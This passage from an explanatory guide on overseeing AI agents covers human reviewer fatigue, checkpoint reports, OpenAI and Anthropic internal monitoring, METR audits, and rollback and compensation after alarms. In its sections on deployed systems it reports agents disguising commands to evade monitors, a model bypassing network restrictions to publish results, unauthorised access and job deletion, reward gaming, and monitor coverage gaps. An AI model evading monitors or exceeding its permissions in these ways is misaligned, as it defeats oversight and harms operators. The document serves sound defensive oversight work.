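| Open contracts between the two firms | Financial firms, and other firms with large derivatives holdings | Other firms |
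|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | Every business day | Every quarter |
| 101–499 | Every week | Every quarter |
| 51–100 | Every week | Every year |
| 50 or fewer | Every quarter | Every year |

The regulation is in force, with later amendments. In Britain, *Portfolio reconciliation*, a rule in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, sets the same daily and weekly thresholds for the first group of firms.

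The European Commission justifies the different frequencies by the firms' different risks and the need to keep the burden proportionate. The frequencies differ much more than the square-root formula would suggest. If each open contract is equally likely to develop an error and a reconciliation has a fixed cost, a firm with ten times as many contracts should reconcile about three times as often. The law requires financial firms with 500 contracts to reconcile daily and those with 50 to reconcile quarterly, which is a difference of about 60 times. If the cost of a reconciliation also grew in proportion to the number of contracts, the formula would give both firms the same interval. The legal thresholds are therefore poor evidence for how many steps an agent should take between checkpoints.

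Basing the frequency of checks on the number of open items is still useful for agents, because their pace varies so much. For example, a check after every 50 unreconciled payments would come sooner when the agent works through a backlog.

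## When the reviewer is a person

The formulas for how often to check an agent assume that every check works equally well. That is reasonable when a program does the checking, but people get tired, get used to approving, and need time to work out what the agent has done since they last looked. These weaknesses affect constant watching, frequent approvals and occasional reviews differently.

### Watching for rare errors

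Psychologists have studied long watches since 1948, when Mackworth tested how well people detect brief, occasional signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. The longer people watch, the fewer signals they detect, and Mackworth found a clear decline after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped considerably.

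Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may get worse at telling signals from other events, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking. In an experiment that varied the share of events that were signals from 2% to 36%, people detected a larger share of the signals when they were more common, but also raised more false alarms.

These experiments used simple signals, such as a slightly brighter flash, so the size of the decline may differ for someone reading an agent's log. Still, if each step of the invoice run took ten seconds, the owner would have to watch for nearly three hours, mostly seeing correct payments. Several short reviews would suit human attention better, even if they covered the same steps.

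### Approving one action after another

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

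The company published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Testers who saw the dangerous command late may have been quicker or less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan, like a checkpoint, lets the user judge many steps together. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they find more errors.

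An approval request can also contain too little information for a sound decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative; for example, it named a script without showing what the script would do to the files.

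People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In data from Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when necessary. The data don't show how many errors these users miss.

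Reviews of finished work can become routine too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly.

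### Returning to a long run

A person who checks on an agent only occasionally avoids constant requests but has to reconstruct more of what it did each time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 people who ran several web tasks at once and returned to review them. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

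The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. Participants found 39% of the wrong answers when they used a flowchart of the agent's actions and 65% when they used a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary designs, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

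In a final study with 12 new participants, an improved checklist linked each item to the log. With the checklist, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

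This false confidence may have arisen partly because the researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark. At a reconciliation checkpoint, the marks should come from independent records.

People without a checklist can also be confident in code whose defects they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a defect the visible tests did not catch. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

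A visible failure made the reviewers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### When to ask the user to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated when an agent should stop and ask a person to confirm its work. They first observed eight people supervising commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel, entering invoices in a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game.

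Most participants followed the same cycle. They first checked the final result. If it seemed wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. Participants began a diagnosis in 35 of 40 runs and made a correction in 33. In five runs, they missed an error.

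Seven of the eight reviewers disliked checking only at the end. The most common fault was a mismatch between the log and the screen. In one case, the log recorded that the agent had selected July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. Let V(i) be the expected time still needed when step i is the last one the user has verified. If the next check comes after step j, that time is

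c + P(i, j) V(j) + Σ F(i, m) [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. P(i, j) is the probability that steps i + 1 through j are all correct, and F(i, m) is the probability that m is the first wrong step after i. V(i) is the lowest value over all choices of j. The formula leaves out the time to explain a correction because the user has to correct every error whatever the schedule.

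The best schedule comes from dynamic programming, a method that solves the last part of a problem first and works backwards. In the paper's example, five steps have success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and c, d and r are each one unit of time. If the user has already verified step 4, only step 5 remains. The user spends one unit confirming it. With a probability of 15%, they also spend one unit on diagnosis and one waiting for the repeat, and then face the same situation again:

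V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.3/0.85 ≈ 1.53.

If step 3 is the last verified step, the user can check after step 4 or wait until step 5. Checking after step 4 leads to an expected time of 3.06. Waiting gives

V(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53) ≈ 2.39,

where 0.1275 is the probability that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong. Waiting is therefore better. Repeating this calculation back to the start gives the full schedule.

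| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The expected time is 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. An early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable.

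Zhou and colleagues describe the schedule as going from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 5, which suggests an extra check after step 3. That check would raise the expected time to about 8.0. However, the pairs match the table if the first number in each is the next step to run, not the last verified one.

### A comparison with checking only at the end

The researchers tested the method on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted its errors, which they modelled on failures of real agents. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a check only at the end.

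The calculated checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred them, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Each confirmation took 38% less time on average because the user had fewer steps to consider.

The benefit depended on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks reduced time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The paired comparisons included only runs with an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving over all runs would therefore be smaller.

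The agent's execution took up about 78% of the measured time. An owner who does other work while the agent runs may care less about that time and more about each interruption, which favours fewer checks than the method recommends.

The study did not compare the calculated checks with continuous watching, so it shows only that some intermediate checks can be better than none. Like the square-root rule for checks by a program, the formula also assumes that the checker, here the user, always recognises a wrong result. This was not true of the programmers who missed 43 of 71 hidden defects.

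### Showing what an approval would do

A reviewer may miss an error because the evidence is several steps back. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this request can't tell that it breaks the user's rule.

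The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original rule and a chronological log of every event. The fourth organised the same facts around the action's consequence. In the example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, and it highlighted the events that supported this.

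| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Rule and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Rule, events and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% credible interval included zero. After adjustment, the difference from the log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also rejected slightly more safe requests, so some of the gain may have come from greater caution.

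The consequence statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress the chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better. But with only 30 decisions per screen, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

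The statements in this experiment were always correct, but in practice a monitor has to find the consequence before it can state it. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 95.0% of violations that were visible in the request itself (38 of 40) and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier events (69 of 80). Without its record of earlier events, it detected only 20% of the second kind. A reviewer who sees no warning therefore can't conclude that the action is safe.

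Real reviewers also see a much smaller share of unsafe requests than the 50% in this study. The experiments on vigilance suggest that reviewers may miss a larger share of unsafe requests when such requests are rare.

### What a checkpoint report should contain

The report has to give the reviewer evidence that could change their decision, or the review is only a formality. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a summary can hide the decisive action, and that the agent that took the action may also write the justification for it. The report should therefore begin with the owner's instruction and the differences found during reconciliation, not with the agent's account of its progress.

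At the checkpoint after 100 invoices, the agent's work did not match the records on four of them. The report might include the following.

| What the report shows | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| The original instruction, word for word | Pay only if the goods have arrived |
| Each difference, with the records behind it | The bank paid $700 for invoice 88, but there is no delivery note |
| The consequence of accepting it | The shop has paid for goods that may never arrive |
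| Whether anyone can undo it | Only if the supplier agrees to a refund |
| The earlier steps that led to it | The delivery rule was missing from the agent's summary when it paid |
| What the records cannot confirm | Whether the goods for the other invoices are undamaged |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable. The earlier steps need their own entry because the studies of summaries and consequence statements both found that a plausible overview can hide an error. For example, if the agent copied a supplier's new account number from an email into the supplier list and a later payment used it, the report should list the email, the change to the list and the payment, with a link to each record.

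The report should also be short, so that the reviewer doesn't end up like the auditors who received more alarms than they could analyse. One line and a link are enough for the 96 invoices that matched, because the reviewer only has to make decisions about the four differences.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" doesn't show whether the review was careful or a rubber stamp. For each of the four decisions, the shop's reviewer should record their reason and the evidence they used.

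Someone else could occasionally add a known error to a practice copy of the report, much as Anthropic replaced a permission request, and tell the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it. This would measure how well the reviews work, and the feedback might keep the reviewer alert. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results on the first three tasks, the programmers fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the next three, up from 28%, although practice may explain part of the gain.

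## What deployed systems do, and what happens after an alarm

OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they monitor the agents working inside their own companies. The monitoring systems mostly read transcripts, but they differ in when they read them and in what happens after an alarm.

### OpenAI's review of finished sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, reviewed each session after it ended, including everything the agent had seen, its tool calls and its reasoning. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

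The monitor therefore has a session's whole history but only the transcript as evidence. Its timing resembles that of a checkpoint at the end of every session, so the delay depends mostly on how long the session lasts. If the invoice run takes ten seconds per step, a reviewer who receives the case 30 minutes after the run ends learns of the first $10 overpayment almost two and a half hours after it happened. By then the shop has lost the full $1,400.

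The monitor detected agents that disguised commands to get past other monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models too readily worked around restrictions to finish a task. It had found no sabotage and no scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals).

According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, as well as others. This is weak evidence that the monitor misses little, because employees report only what they notice, and faults that both they and the monitor overlook are not counted. Planting known errors, as the researchers did with the procurement records, would give a better estimate of how many faults the monitor misses. The monitor may also share blind spots with the agents, since it is a similar model. OpenAI partly addresses this by having other monitors, including older models,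 read the same sessions.

### Sessions that the monitor never reads

METR later tested OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, for agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, the monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic. METR also found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

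The two coverage figures can both be right, because OpenAI's is for coding traffic in March and METR's is for agents running on stronger models several months later. Low coverage limits how much even a good monitor can catch. At METR's coverage estimates, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions it reads would catch between 68% and 85% of all bad sessions, assuming they are equally common in the traffic it doesn't read.

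Anthropic's oversight has had gaps too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's report, mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks. It also describes an unmonitored agent that deleted many computing jobs. The damage revealed what had happened, but Anthropic had no record from which to judge the agent's intent.

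A lack of alarms can mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was switched off. A company can tell these apart by checking whether the monitor scored every agent session. A program compares the computing system's list of sessions with the monitor's list of scored sessions, and someone explains any session missing from the monitor's list. Running this check often takes little effort, because nobody has to judge what the agents did.

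### A monitor that can pause a long run

OpenAI's older safeguards judged actions individually, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that these controls had failed with an internal model trained to work for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

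In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past its network restrictions, and published the results. A monitor reading along during that hour could have stopped it, while a review after the session would have come too late.

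OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs. It also added the trajectory monitor, which alerts the user when it pauses a session. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. The company did not report a detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of cases. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. Because the situations came from failures OpenAI already knew about, the result is encouraging for those failures but provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI also did not report a comparison with a step-level monitor,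 so the gain from reading the whole trajectory remains unknown.

Readers should also treat the severity ratings with some caution. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. An owner who tests a monitor should rate an action by what it could have done, since a similar command may succeed next time.

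OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version was deliberately quick to interrupt, and OpenAI has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary pauses.

### Anthropic's monitoring, in its own account and METR's

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. These distinctions matter because a late alarm can still limit reversible harm.

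Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a gap in that monitoring. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company already monitored its internal coding agents, but it had mostly checked tests afterwards with automated reviews of a sample of transcripts, which can easily miss a rare incident.

Anthropic has since built a real-time classifier. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

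In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

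The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged a description of the monitoring without testing it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They also assessed the monitoring as it was before the changes Anthropic announced at the end of August, so the review doesn't show how well the new classifier works.

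In an earlier METR assessment, a researcher did try to get past the monitors and succeeded with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. METR still thought that the models of the time would find the monitors very hard to defeat. Both assessments rest partly on what models cannot yet do, so a monitor that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor.

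### A search through old transcripts

The closest thing to a periodic review in these accounts is Anthropic's search for further incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30.

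To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. The company found this out in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Here too, the problem was an incomplete list of what to review.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

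The search covered a huge amount of work, but Anthropic ran it in response to an incident and examined only transcripts. A reconciliation checkpoint would run on a schedule and compare the transcripts with independent records. For these tests, the network's log of outgoing connections would be a suitable record. A test environment that is supposed to have no internet access should have no such connections, so a program could report the first one without interpreting the agent's reasoning. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests to monitor network activity as well as the model's thinking and actions.

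### Blocking an action or pausing the run

An alarm can lead to five kinds of response, which an operator can combine. They differ in what they require and in whether they still work after the agent's action has had an effect outside the system, for example when the bank has sent a payment.

| Response | Needs a saved state? | After an effect has left the system |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | No | Too late for that action |
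| Pause the run | Only to resume after a shutdown | Prevents further effects |
| Roll back | Yes, from before the fault | Restores internal files but not the outside world |
| Compensate, for example by reversing a payment | No, but needs a record of the effect | Sometimes works, often with another party's help |
| Escalate to a person | No | Depends on what the person can still do |

Blocking is the only response that prevents the flagged action from having any effect. But the agent may try again in another way. Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each forbidden attempt, independent of the others. If the agent can continue after each block and makes up to ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the first block ends the run, the chance is 10%.

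This is a good reason to end the task after a block, as Anthropic's classifier does in its tests. In ordinary work, however, that policy could waste hours of progress, because a single false alarm could end a long run. An operator could end the run after a serious attempt and pause it after a doubtful one, so that a person can decide what to do before the agent tries again.

A pause also has to come at a suitable moment. In the shop, the agent pays an invoice and then enters the payment in the ledger. If the monitor stops the run between the two steps, the bank has paid but the ledger shows nothing, and the agent may pay again when it resumes. The software should either let the agent finish the ledger entry or record that it is missing. It also has to stop payments the agent has already scheduled, because these can go out while the agent is paused.

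### Returning to a saved state

Rollback works well when everything the fault affected is inside the saved state. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back a model in training that had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and add too many disclaimers, apparently because this earned reward. The company discarded three days of training, restored a version that predated the behaviour, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not relearn it.

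The owner has to restore the agent from a state saved before the fault, which can occur long before the alarm. In the run with the delivery charges, the reviewer finds the overpayments at step 500, but the agent wrote its mistaken note at about step 304. The state saved at step 500 contains that note, so the owner has to return to the one from step 250. An operator should therefore keep saved states going back at least as far as the longest detection delay it expects.

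Restoring the whole database would erase any work other people did in it after step 250, such as the shop staff's corrections to supplier addresses. The alternative is to undo only the agent's changes, which requires a reliable record of who changed what.

Agents have been poor at undoing their own changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models had to do this after long runs while leaving users' work intact. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.18 out of 1 for perfectly undoing its changes and 0.53 for preserving users' work, up from 0.01 and 0.08 for its predecessor, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI chose difficult cases and has released stronger models since March, so these scores don't measure how often current agents fail. They are still a reason to have separate software keep the saved states and the record of changes.

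Rollback can also create a new error when some effects are outside the saved state. If the owner restores the shop's files and the agent's context to step 250 to correct $400 in overpayments, both will show invoices 51 to 100 as unpaid, although the bank has already paid them. An agent that continued from there would pay them again, sending out $25,000 in duplicate payments at an average of $500 per invoice. The earlier formula for repeated work applies only when an agent can safely redo every step.

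The owner has to reconcile the restored ledger with the bank statement before the agent continues. The agent then starts with a correct list of paid invoices and without its mistaken note. Payment references that the bank accepts only once would add a second protection against paying twice, provided the agent reuses each invoice's original reference after the restart.

### Compensating for effects outside the system

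The $400 is still missing after the rollback. To recover it, the owner has to compensate, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking the suppliers for refunds or deducting the charges from the next orders. Either option requires a list of the 40 overpayments, which the owner can compile from the bank statement and the purchase orders without a saved state.

Compensation often depends on other people. A regular supplier will probably agree to a credit, but a fraudster will not return a payment. Seeking compensation can also cost more than it recovers. If each refund request takes $5 of the owner's time and four suppliers in ten agree to repay $10, the average request recovers $4, for a net loss of $1. The owner might do better to send one request per supplier instead of one per invoice.

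Information is harder to take back than money. OpenAI quickly closed the public post that its model had made, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the benchmark cited it. Restoring a saved copy of the model's work could not have undone that use either. An operator can make some leaked information useless, for instance by changing a password, but it can't do this for a customer's medical history.

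An agent shouldn't carry out compensation unsupervised if the fault may still be in its context. For example, an agent that has confused two suppliers could ask the wrong one for a refund. Each compensating payment should go through at least the same checks as an original payment.

### Calling a person

When the right response is unclear, the monitor can escalate the case to a person. The agent can also ask a person for confirmation before a sensitive action. In OpenAI's test of whether GPT-5.4 Thinking asked for confirmation when required, the model scored 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.94 for other actions. But an agent asks only if it recognises that the action is sensitive.

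A person can also dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic monitors the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, because a flawed task can reward a model for cheating. Problems had been appearing faster than people could deal with them before the company paused changes to these tasks for about a month. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

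The operator also has to decide what the agent does while waiting for an answer. If the shop's agent continues at ten seconds per step and the owner takes 30 minutes to answer, it pays another 36 invoices and loses another $360 through delivery charges. Stopping everything avoids that loss but wastes the agent's time if most alarms are false. In the shop, the agent could keep reading invoices and looking up orders while the software holds all payments. If the owner doesn't answer, the payments stay on hold, because a late payment is usually easier to correct than a wrong one.
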